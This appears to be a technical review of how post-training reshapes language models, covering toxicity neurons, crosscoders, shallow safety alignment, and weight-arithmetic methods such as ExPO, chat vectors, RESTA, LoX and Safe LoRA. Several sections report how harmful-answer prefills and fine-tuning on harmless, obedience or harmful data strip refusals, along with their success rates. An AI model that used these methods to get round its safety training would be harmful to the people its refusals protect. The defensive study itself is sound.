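The activation function f passes positive inputs nearly unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. A neuron's value vector raises the scores of tokens whose output vectors point in a similar direction, so comparing these vectors shows which words the neuron promotes.

To find the neurons behind toxic text, the team trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's hidden states for 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or not. The probe was right 94% of the time, and its weights gave a direction associated with toxicity. The team then picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. The closest ones mostly promoted swear words and insults. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the hidden state near the end of the network lowered average toxicity from 0.453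 to 0.305.

The researchers then ran DPO on the base model without an SFT stage. They built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences, with GPT-2's continuation as the chosen answer and a deliberately toxic one as the rejected answer. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly from 21.7 to 23.3.

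The toxic value vectors were still there, as every parameter vector, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons activated less because the hidden states reaching them had shifted. As a simplified example, suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and the hidden state is (0.3, 2). The inner product is 0.3 and the neuron activates at about 0.19. If earlier layers shift the hidden state by (−0.5, 0), the inner product becomes −0.2 and the activation falls to about −0.08. The neuron stops promoting its words, although its weights haven't changed.

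Lee and colleagues traced the shift to many small changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors there had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because most neurons are inactive on any given input and have slightly negative activations. If a value vector moves by −0.01 along some direction and its neuron's activation is −0.1, the neuron's contribution along that direction increases by 0.001, and a thousand such neurons together add 1.

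Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's KL constraint kept the individual changes small. But that constraint applies to the model's outputs, and in Mukherjee and colleagues' GRPO runs a drift penalty barely affected how many weights changed. A low learning rate and a short run could explain the small changes equally well. Lee and colleagues also used the same probe to generate the toxic answers and to find the toxic neurons, which made a tidy result more likely.

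### Many small shifts

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the effect comes from the toxic neurons. They trained four base models on the same pairs, then set selected neurons in each original model to their average activations in the DPO-trained version. If lower activation of the toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, changing those neurons alone should have reproduced most of it.

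| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons | Toxicity with four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for about a quarter of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 and much less in the larger models. The GPT-2 figures differ from the earlier ones because a different classifier scored toxicity here. The rest of the drop came from small shifts in neurons throughout the MLP layers. DPO's effect was the net result of 52% to 58% of neurons contributing less to the toxic direction than before and the others contributing more.

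The neurons that contribute less toxicity after DPO fall into four groups, depending on whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. For example, a neuron with a toxic value vector and a positive activation contributes less toxicity if its activation drops. A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity adds a little toxicity when its activation is −0.2, because the negative activation reverses the vector's direction. Raising the activation to −0.1 halves that contribution.

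Changing all four groups at once reproduced most or all of DPO's effect, as the last column shows. In GPT-2 and Mistral it reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because the team had left out neurons whose shifts increased toxicity. A stricter test used no information from the DPO model. The researchers adjusted the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by 1% each, choosing the sign of each adjustment by the neuron's group. Toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, though the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well.

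In both studies, DPO redirects the computation and leaves the capacity for toxic text largely intact. The studies differ on how local the change is, and the later evidence for a diffuse change is stronger because it covers four models and measures the neurons' effect on the output. Both studies concern rude language in base models with no SFT. Refusal is a different kind of behaviour, which released models mostly learn during SFT.

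### Rewriting and reweighting

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared SFT and DPO by training Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of two behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each behaviour, they selected the MLP neurons whose activity best predicted it, 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. They then found the few main directions along which those activations varied together, and called the subspace spanned by these directions a chart.

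Training could change a behaviour by moving the chart itself, which they call rewriting, or by leaving the chart in place and changing how often the model's states enter it or how strongly it affects the output, which they call reweighting. They measured movement by the overlap between the charts before and after training, which is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. Identical charts have an overlap of 1. Two planes that share one line and meet at 60° have angles of 0° and 60°, so their overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

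| Training | More repetition | Less repetition | More sycophancy | Less sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO from the base model | 0.960 | 0.920 | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| SFT | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.721 | 0.605 |

The average overlap with the base model's chart was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT. Running DPO after SFT reduced the overlap further in all four cases. Most released instruct models have gone through both stages, so the last row is the closest to them.

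Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite and reward-based training mostly reweights. One weakness of the comparison is that DPO also changed the behaviour less. After SFT, the models trained for more and for less sycophancy scored 0.886 and 0.442 on one measure of it. The corresponding DPO models scored 0.370 and 0.342, so training in opposite directions produced nearly the same behaviour. A method that changes behaviour so little would probably leave the chart nearly intact. A fairer test would compare SFT and DPO runs that changed the behaviour equally.

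"Rewriting" may also be too strong a word for SFT, because the base model's chart still separated examples with and without the behaviour 81% to 97% as well as the new chart did. The evidence for reweighting is even weaker, because the measures of how often states entered the chart and how strongly the chart affected the output varied with the condition and the estimation method.

### Features found only in the chat model

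A crosscoder compares two models by learning one dictionary of features, or recurring patterns, from which it can rebuild the hidden states of both. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and if the base model's direction has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Anthropic's interpretability team first applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024). Out of a million features, only four to five thousand were specific to each model, and nearly all the shared ones pointed the same way in both. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret, and *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that such features tend to be active often and on unrelated inputs. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025)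 then showed that most of the apparently chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B were artefacts. The training loss penalises the length of each direction, so it can shrink a base direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature. It can also cause the crosscoder to represent one shared feature twice, once as a chat-only feature and once as a combination of others in the base model. A different loss, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch, largely fixed both problems. The chat-only features that remained included several for different grounds for refusal, and 40% were active mainly on the chat template's marker tokens. BatchTopK still misses some changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), it found the relevant features in at most five of ten narrowly fine-tuned models, while a revised design found them in all ten. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new feature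 from an old one that now responds to different inputs, so they can't show how much of the refusal mechanism was already in the base model.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Llama's answers were harmful 68.6% of the time and Gemma's 85.4%. Starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could make them look safe just by changing how their answers begin.

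The team then measured where in an answer the aligned models differ from their bases. They took a harmful answer y to each prompt x, gave both models the prompt and the answer up to some position k, and compared the probabilities for the next token:

D_k = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

In both model families, the aligned model's next-token predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models predicted its next words in much the same way. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

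Suppose a base model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the answer a probability of 0.8 once that token is in place. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer drops to 0.0008. A normal safety test would show a large improvement, but the model would still complete the answer with a probability of 0.8 if it got past the first token.

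The divergence curve alone does not prove this. On ordinary chat requests, Minder and colleagues found that the KL divergence between Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions was more than three times as high over the opening tokens as over whole answers, so an early peak is not specific to safety. Later tokens are also easier to predict from the text so far, which leaves any two models less room to differ. The stronger evidence is behavioural. Llama 2 7B Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time when its answer already contained the first five tokens of a harmful reply, and 57.0% of the time when it contained the first forty.

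### Why training stops at the surface

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the examples models are trained on. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful reply and then refuse. In RLHF the policy learns from its own samples, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, the reward model has almost no harmful openings to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. In supervised training, the size of the gradient on the correct token's raw score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the gradient is 0.99. If it gives a later word in the refusal a probability of 0.95, the gradient is 0.05. Training therefore mostly changes the opening words. Their theorem extends the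 argument to DPO.

The theorem assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. The training signal there is still half its maximum, so the effect is weaker than the theorem implies. But even a strong signal on the later words of a refusal would only teach the model to finish refusals, not to stop a harmful answer it has started. DPO also trains on harmful text, as the rejected answer, so it could in principle affect later tokens in harmful answers.

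### Training safety deeper

To give a model that practice, Qi and colleagues made 256 examples that each combined a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse from the start half the time, and otherwise to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, even mid-sentence. They also trained the model on its own earlier answers to harmless requests, to preserve its other behaviour.

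The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. The rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after five harmful tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% after forty. The model's win rate on a test of ordinary chat answers fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Against prompts with an automatically optimised suffix, the failure rate only halved, from 36.5% to 18.4%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safety training.

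The order of the preference data can also affect how strongly DPO suppresses the later parts of unsafe answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests three models with standard DPO and with DPO done in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the average suppression per token was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training.

### Whether recent models are still shallow

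Papers from 2026 still describe current safety training as shallow, but some, such as *ShallowDefend*, rely on the original measurements from the 2024 study. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* has newer evidence, though from models its researchers trained themselves. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens that a base model still favours more than its aligned version does. Harmful contexts had 50% more of these tokens than harmless contexts at the first three positions, and 40% more from the 16th token onwards. The gap shrinks only slightly with depth, and most of the tokens were punctuation and formatting, so the count is weak evidence about safety.

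A model may also detect that an answer is harmful and still continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from a model's hidden states as the answer goes on. The signal is clear mainly when the researchers insert the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the answer's own tokens. In these models, the link between detecting harm and choosing the next word is shallow.

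Reasoning models are harder to account for because their first tokens begin a long chain of thought. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning switched on and off. Safety was poor only with reasoning on, when the models failed to refuse 54% to 64% of a set of adversarial prompts. The team then trained the models so that the hidden state before reasoning starts would predict whether a safe model would refuse, alongside ordinary training on refusals and helpful answers. On a separate set of 313 harmful prompts, failure rates fell from 51–66% to 5–7%. This method makes the initial decision about whether to refuse more reliable, but does not try to extend safety through the answer.

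Other methods put the safety decision inside the reasoning. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the conversation before it decides. The divergence between its trained and untrained versions is spread over that assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which uses checkable signals to reward safe reasoning, reports high divergence from the starting model throughout answers to safety prompts and low divergence on general ones. That pattern suggests a deep and well-targeted change, but divergence measures only how much the probabilities moved, so a model that answered every harmful prompt with gibberish would also score high at every position.

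## Adding and extrapolating differences between checkpoints

Researchers can build a new model from existing checkpoints without further training. They subtract one checkpoint from another, multiply the difference by a chosen number and add the result to a third. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called such a difference a task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

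θ_new = θ + λτ

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights and λ is the scale. If θ is the base model, a λ of 1 gives the tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, values above 1 extrapolate past the tuned model, and negative values move away from it.

The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model, only 0.8% of its outputs were toxic, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. The team also summed the vectors of two image classifiers, and the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the individual classifiers' accuracy. A sum of all eight vectors kept 91.2%.

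*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a partial explanation. When two task vectors are added to a model, its internal features are close to the sum of the features of two models with one vector each. It is still unclear why adding features should produce a model that can do both tasks.

### When subtraction makes sense

The models must share an architecture, since otherwise their matrices have different shapes. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) avoids this requirement by using text instead of weights. Training examples are generated using a score based on a post-trained model and its base, and a model of any architecture can then learn from them.

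The models also need a common pretrained ancestor. Suppose that in one network the first hidden unit responds to questions and the second to computer code, while a separately pretrained network has them the other way round. If fine-tuning changed the first network's question unit, adding that change to the second network would alter its code unit. Ilharco and colleagues worked only with models derived from the same pretrained weights.

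Vocabularies must match because each row of the embedding matrix (the first layer) and the output layer belongs to one token. If a developer adds Chinese tokens to one checkpoint, its matrices no longer have the same number of rows as the other's. If the number is the same but the order differs, the arithmetic still runs but applies one token's change to a different token.

If one checkpoint is stored in float32 and the other in bfloat16, their difference includes rounding errors, which can be larger than the changes that DPO made. Rounding can also undo an edit. Suppose DPO raised a weight by one bfloat16 step, from 0.5000 to 0.5039. Extrapolating with a scale of 0.3 should add another 0.0012, but the next value that bfloat16 can store is 0.0039 away, so saving the result in that format rounds the weight back to 0.5039.

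### Why the origin matters

Even when all these conditions hold, the result depends on which checkpoint is subtracted. Suppose one weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.20 after SFT and 1.21 after DPO. Extrapolating by half from the SFT checkpoint gives

1.21 + 0.5 × (1.21 − 1.20) = 1.215

and extrapolating by half from the base gives

1.21 + 0.5 × (1.21 − 1.00) = 1.315

The second step is 21 times as long, and SFT accounts for 0.100 of its 0.105 length. Therefore, if someone uses the base because the SFT checkpoint is unavailable, they are mostly amplifying SFT.

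### ExPO

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, used the SFT checkpoint as the origin. They had noticed that interpolating between an SFT model and its DPO or RLHF successor usually gives a model of intermediate quality. They then supposed that the successor was itself an intermediate point between the SFT model and some better model:

θ₁ = (1 − γ) · θ₀ + γ · θ₂

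θ₀ is the SFT model, θ₁ the preference-trained model, θ₂ the hypothetical better one, and γ a number between 0 and 1. Solving for θ₂ and writing α for 1/γ − 1 gives their method, ExPO:

θ₂ = θ₁ + α · (θ₁ − θ₀)

If preference training had covered 80% of the distance, for example, γ would be 0.8 and α would be 0.25.

Their argument that the better model exists uses a first-order approximation. Let Ω(θ) measure how well a model matches human preferences, and let Δθ be θ₁ − θ₀. For a small step,

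Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α · ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ

Extrapolating along Δθ helps if quality is still rising in that direction when training stops. Zheng and colleagues think this is likely, because the drift penalty limits how far the policy moves and the training signal is noisy.

The approximation doesn't show how far to extrapolate. Suppose quality along the line is 1 − (t − 1.4)², with the SFT model at t = 0 and the DPO model at t = 1, where quality is 0.84. At α = 0.4, the approximation predicts 1.16, but the true value is 1.00, the peak. At α = 1, quality falls to 0.64, lower than the DPO model's.

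If a model's token scores changed in proportion to its weights, ExPO would multiply the shift in those scores by 1 + α. By the DPO formula, training with β divided by the same factor would have roughly the same effect, so an α of 0.3 would be like lowering β from 0.1 to about 0.077. On this reading, ExPO should help models that training kept too close to the reference policy and do little for models that had already moved too far from it.

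The team tried five values of α between 0.1 and 0.5 and kept the one with the highest average reward-model score on held-out prompts. The reward model was not used to train the models under test. For a model with 7 billion weights, the search needs only one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The team applied ExPO to twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, and all twelve improved on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations. The AlpacaEval 2 results for six of them are below.

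| Model | Preference training | Win rate, before and after | Adjusted for length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 1.8B | RLHF | 3.8%, 5.2% | 4.0%, 4.3% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO | 10.2%, 11.1% | 13.2%, 14.0% |
| InternLM2 7B | RLHF | 20.5%, 28.1% | 18.3%, 22.7% |
| Llama 3 8B (Salesforce) | Iterative DPO | 29.2%, 32.7% | 36.0%, 37.8% |
| InternLM2 20B | RLHF | 36.1%, 46.2% | 24.9%, 27.2% |
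| Tülu 2 70B | DPO | 15.4%, 23.0% | 21.2%, 25.7% |

Across the twelve models, the average gain fell from 4.4 points to 2.1 when the test corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

A controlled experiment also suggests that length is a factor. The team trained DPO models from one SFT checkpoint on different fractions of the same preference data. The win rates are adjusted for length.

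| Share of data | DPO | DPO with ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

With ExPO, the model trained on 20% of the data beat the model trained on all of it. With 40% of the data, even a very small α made the answers much longer without a lasting gain in quality. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned from the data to write longer answers, because they tend to win, and that extrapolation amplified this tendency. Higher learning rates and extra epochs also reduced the benefit of ExPO, as the comparison with β would predict.

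None of the benchmarks measured whether the models still refused harmful requests. ExPO strengthens whatever the preference stage taught. For Tülu 3 8B, that stage lowered the safety score, so extrapolating from its SFT checkpoint could well lower it further.

ExPO also failed with other choices of origin. Extrapolating from a base model through its SFT model made the answers worse. Extrapolating from one Mistral instruct model through another with a different base produced a model that collapsed. Doing the same with two instruct versions of Gemma 7B, which Google may have trained separately, gave no benefit. The method therefore needs the SFT checkpoint from which preference training began. This ruled out the best-known open models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, because their developers had not released those checkpoints.

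### Transferring the base-to-instruct difference

The base-to-instruct difference is easier to obtain and can be useful for transferring all of post-training at once. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) subtracted the Llama 2 base weights from those of Llama 2 Chat, then added the result to a Llama 2 13B base model they had trained further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. GPT-4 gave the answers to 80 translated questions a score out of 10. The model with the chat vector scored 7.03, compared with 6.13 for one fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese examples and 7.37 for one with both. For a Korean model, the scores were 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with fine-tuning.

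Refusals transferred too. On Chinese prompts involving insults, 66.0% of the fine-tuned model's answers were unsafe, compared with 13.5% for the model with the chat vector and 7.5% for the model with both fine-tuning and the chat vector. These results don't show how much RLHF contributed, because the vector also contains the effects of Meta's SFT.

On a second Chinese model the vector had a side effect, which the team could only partly fix by changing the scale.

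| Chinese-LLaMA 13B with | Score out of 10 | Safety prompts answered in Chinese | Unsafe answers, insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7.58 | 100% | 5.0% |
| Chat vector | 7.07 | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Half the chat vector | 4.61 | 99.9% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuning and chat vector | 7.86 | 48.1% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning and half the chat vector | 7.89 | 100% | 1.5% |

Adding the full vector gave the model the ability to chat but also a habit of answering in English. Halving the vector restored answers in Chinese but lost most of the safety, unless fine-tuning had already taught the model to follow instructions. No single scale could keep the wanted part of the difference and remove the rest.

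Huang and colleagues left out the embedding and output layers when vocabularies differed. For Breeze, a Chinese model based on Mistral 7B, they added half of the Mistral instruct vector to the other layers. The resulting model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruct version.

Developers still use the method. *EstLLM* (2026) describes adding a chat vector to an Estonian model already trained with SFT and DPO. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applies the same subtraction to reasoning models and adds the result to Japanese language models.

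### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task often weakens its refusals, even when the new data are harmless. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to repair this with RESTA, a method that adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. They made the vector by undoing the safety training in a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat and subtracting that copy from the original. Both models could follow instructions, so the difference consisted mainly of safety behaviour. They did not use the base-to-instruct difference because it mixes safety with helpfulness.

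They fine-tuned the chat model on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on mathematics, then added half of the safety vector to each resulting model. Averaged over three existing sets of harmful questions, this cut unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in the models fine-tuned with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in the fully fine-tuned models. For the LoRA figure, the team also dropped 30% of the fine-tuning changes at random and enlarged the rest to compensate; without that step, the rate was 6.2%. Adding the vector reduced performance on the new tasks by about 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

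The repair worked less well in other languages. On Chinese versions of the team's own harmful questions, the LoRA models gave unsafe answers 55.1% of the time before the repair and 37.8% after it, compared with 15.3% for the original chat model. All of these tests used one 7-billion-weight model, and the vector came from the same model. *LSSF* (2026) describes a successor method that adds back only low-rank safety components.

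### Low-rank extrapolation

RESTA works after the damage is done, so it can't help if the person fine-tuning the model wants it to be unsafe. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tried to strengthen a model before release. They extrapolated as in ExPO, but only along the leading singular directions of each matrix's change:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · U_k U_kᵀ ΔW

ΔW is the change from alignment training, and the columns of U_k are its first k singular directions on the output side. Multiplying by U_k U_kᵀ keeps only the part of ΔW in those directions. If ΔW has singular values of 5 and 1, extrapolating with k = 1 and α = 1.25 raises the 5 to 11.25 and leaves the 1 unchanged. Full-rank extrapolation with the same α would also raise the 1 to 2.25.

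The team made its own aligned model by running DPO on Llama 2 7B with 65,600 pairs from HH-RLHF. The recipe lists no SFT stage, so the difference between the aligned and base weights is the change made by DPO. They set k to 6, the smallest number of directions that preserved the model's safety. After applying LoX with an α of 1.25, they fine-tuned the model on several datasets and tested it on 100 harmful requests.

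| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| 10 examples urging total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

The obedience result is an average of three runs that ranged from 12% to 77%. LoX reduced harmful answers only from 69% to 66% in a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca.

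LoX made the aligned model safer but less helpful, lowering its helpfulness score before any fine-tuning from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale of 1 to 5. The samples that Perin and colleagues published include one-word refusals such as "No" and "None". Full-rank extrapolation with the same scaling factor lowered helpfulness further, to 1.53, and produced broken text, but that factor is well above the maximum of 0.5 used for ExPO. At 0.5, full-rank extrapolation protected the model from the obedience examples better than the rank-6 version did, with 51% harmful answers compared with 97.6%.

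Perin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the leading directions. Their evidence is that these directions make up a smaller share of the total weight change after fine-tuning. But the share would fall even if fine-tuning left the safety directions untouched. Suppose the weight change has length 3 in those directions and length 4 at right angles to them. Its total length is 5, so the share is 0.6. If fine-tuning adds a change of length 12 at right angles to both parts, the total length becomes 13 and the share falls to 0.23, although the safety part still has length 3. The table gives better evidence that the leading directions matter, because for those results the team changed the directions and measured the effect.

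### When merging fails

The methods so far mostly add one difference to one model. Merging combines the changes from two or more training runs, usually by averaging the finished weights. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that merging works for SFT models and fails for RLVR models. The paper merges pairs of public models that share a starting checkpoint, using several methods, and tests the merged models on mathematics. The scores below are for plain averaging on the MATH benchmark.

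| Pair | Starting model | Parents | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, 1.5B | 33.9 | 52.8 and 67.5 | 47.3 |
| RLVR, 1.5B | 33.9 | 67.5 and 63.0 | 48.3 |
| SFT, 1.5B | 33.9 | 40.8 and 57.2 | 45.3 |
| RLVR, 7B | 71.5 | 72.5 and 80.1 | 63.0 |
| RLVR, 7B | 71.5 | 80.1 and 77.6 | 60.8 |
| SFT, 7B | 71.5 | 71.5 and 45.5 | 71.9 |

Wu and colleagues base their explanation on the sparsity of RLVR's stored updates. The changes made by two RLVR runs were almost at right angles in every layer, and they conclude that each run finds its own fragile shortcut, which averaging destroys. Their remedy, SAR-Merging, finds weights that the two runs moved in opposite directions and keeps the change to which the model's output is more sensitive. This raised the first 7B pair's score from 63.0 to 70.8, still slightly below the starting model's score.

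Near-orthogonality alone can't be the cause. Ilharco and colleagues found that their task vectors were also nearly orthogonal, and suggested that this allowed the vectors to be added with little interference. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also treats near-orthogonality as a condition for addition to work.

Averaging weakens orthogonal changes. If one run moves the weights by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which keeps half of each change and has a length of 0.71 instead of 1. *Improving General Text Embedding Model* (2024) reports that both the length and the direction of the merged change affect how well merged embedding models perform. Dilution fits the results for the smaller RLVR models well. The parents in the first pair gained 26.2 points on average over their starting model, and the merged model gained 13.4, about half.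 Some of the apparent destruction may therefore be two useful changes at half strength. Even in these models, though, dilution doesn't explain the whole loss, because adding the changes instead of averaging them recovered only about 3 more points, while SAR-Merging, which also resolves conflicts between them, recovered about 11.

Dilution can't explain the results for the 7B RLVR models, which fell well below their starting point. Either the two changes must interact badly, or the test must have suited the merged models poorly. The parents came from different groups, which may have trained them on different prompt formats. The published scores also need checking, because two 1.5B pairs have identical plain-averaging scores, to two decimal places, on both benchmarks.

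The contrast with SFT is also weaker than it looks. The 1.5B SFT merge scored below its parents' average on MATH too. The 7B SFT merge beat that average by 13 points, but one parent had lost 26 points during training, and merging brought the score back to about its level before that training.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found that reinforcement learning checkpoints can combine smoothly. They trained models to write programs, starting every run from the same SFT checkpoint and changing only how strictly the tests punished slow code. They then combined the weights of the models trained with the most lenient tests (α = 0) and the strictest (α = 1). Moving α from −0.5 to 1.5 steadily reduced failures from slow code and increased wrong answers, while the share of problems solved hardly changed. Outside this range, the models began to run out of tokens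 before finishing. At α = 2, correct programs still ran 1.14 times as fast on average as those of the strictest model. The pattern held for models with 7 and 32 billion weights, though the 7B model broke down at less extreme values of α.

ExPO got no benefit with Gemma from the difference between separately trained models. These two runs were also trained separately, but the difference between them worked because they shared a starting point and differed in only one respect. The models that Wu and colleagues merged also shared a starting point, but they differed in data, algorithm and developer.

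Wu and colleagues tested no models trained with DPO or with a learned reward model, and their account applies only partly to such models. DPO also changes few of the stored weights, but two DPO runs that Mukherjee and colleagues compared had more changed weights in common than chance would predict. This overlap doesn't show that the runs changed those weights in the same direction. The closest evidence on merging is from *Rewarded soups* (2023), which found that averaging models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards sometimes worked better than training one model on the rewards together. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself make models impossible to merge. Two DPO models are more likely to merge well if both start from the same SFT checkpoint. Comparing the merged model with that checkpoint and with the two DPO models would show whether merging had only diluted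 the effects of training or had damaged the model.

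## Using the aligned-minus-base difference to protect safety during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken an instruct checkpoint's refusals even when none of the new examples is harmful. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on about 50,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. GPT-4 rated its answers to harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), and the average rose from 1.058 to 2.25. Llama 3 8B Instruct was more resistant. At a suitable learning rate, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose by only about 3 percentage points.

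RESTA adds a safety vector to repair a model that fine-tuning has made less safe, and LoX tries to protect the model beforehand by enlarging the weight change from alignment training. Safe LoRA uses the weight difference between the aligned model and its base to decide which fine-tuning changes to keep. This relies on the assumption that the difference reflects the developer's safety training, so changes along it should be safe, but changes in other directions may not be.

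### How Safe LoRA works

The method runs after fine-tuning and needs no data or further training. The user has already trained a LoRA addition, ΔW, to some of the instruct model's matrices. For each of these matrices, Safe LoRA computes

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The ideal unaligned model would be a copy of the instruct model with its safety training undone, as in RESTA. Few users have one, so Hsu and colleagues use the released base model instead, and V becomes the instruct weights minus the base weights. They tried both versions of V on a model fine-tuned on harmful examples and got nearly the same harmfulness scores.

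The next step turns V into a matrix that should keep only the part of ΔW that lies in V's output directions. The textbook formula for such a projector is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. Computing the inverse took 2.17 seconds per layer on a fast graphics card. Hsu and colleagues therefore made a cheaper version their default, which took 0.0086 seconds:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

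Here ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.

Finally, the program computes the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW for each matrix, and replaces ΔW with CΔW if the similarity is below a threshold τ. A higher threshold changes more matrices, which tends to make the model safer but worse at the new task.

### Reported results

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on 100 harmful examples, on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with those 100 examples, and on Alpaca. The task score is MT-Bench (out of 10) for models trained on the harmful examples alone or on Alpaca, and word overlap with reference summaries for models trained on the mixture.

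| Model and data | Harmfulness, LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.055 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, mixture | 2.63 | 1.297 | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmful examples | 4.637 | 1.10 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, mixture | 1.65 | 1.268 | 49.4% | 49.0% |
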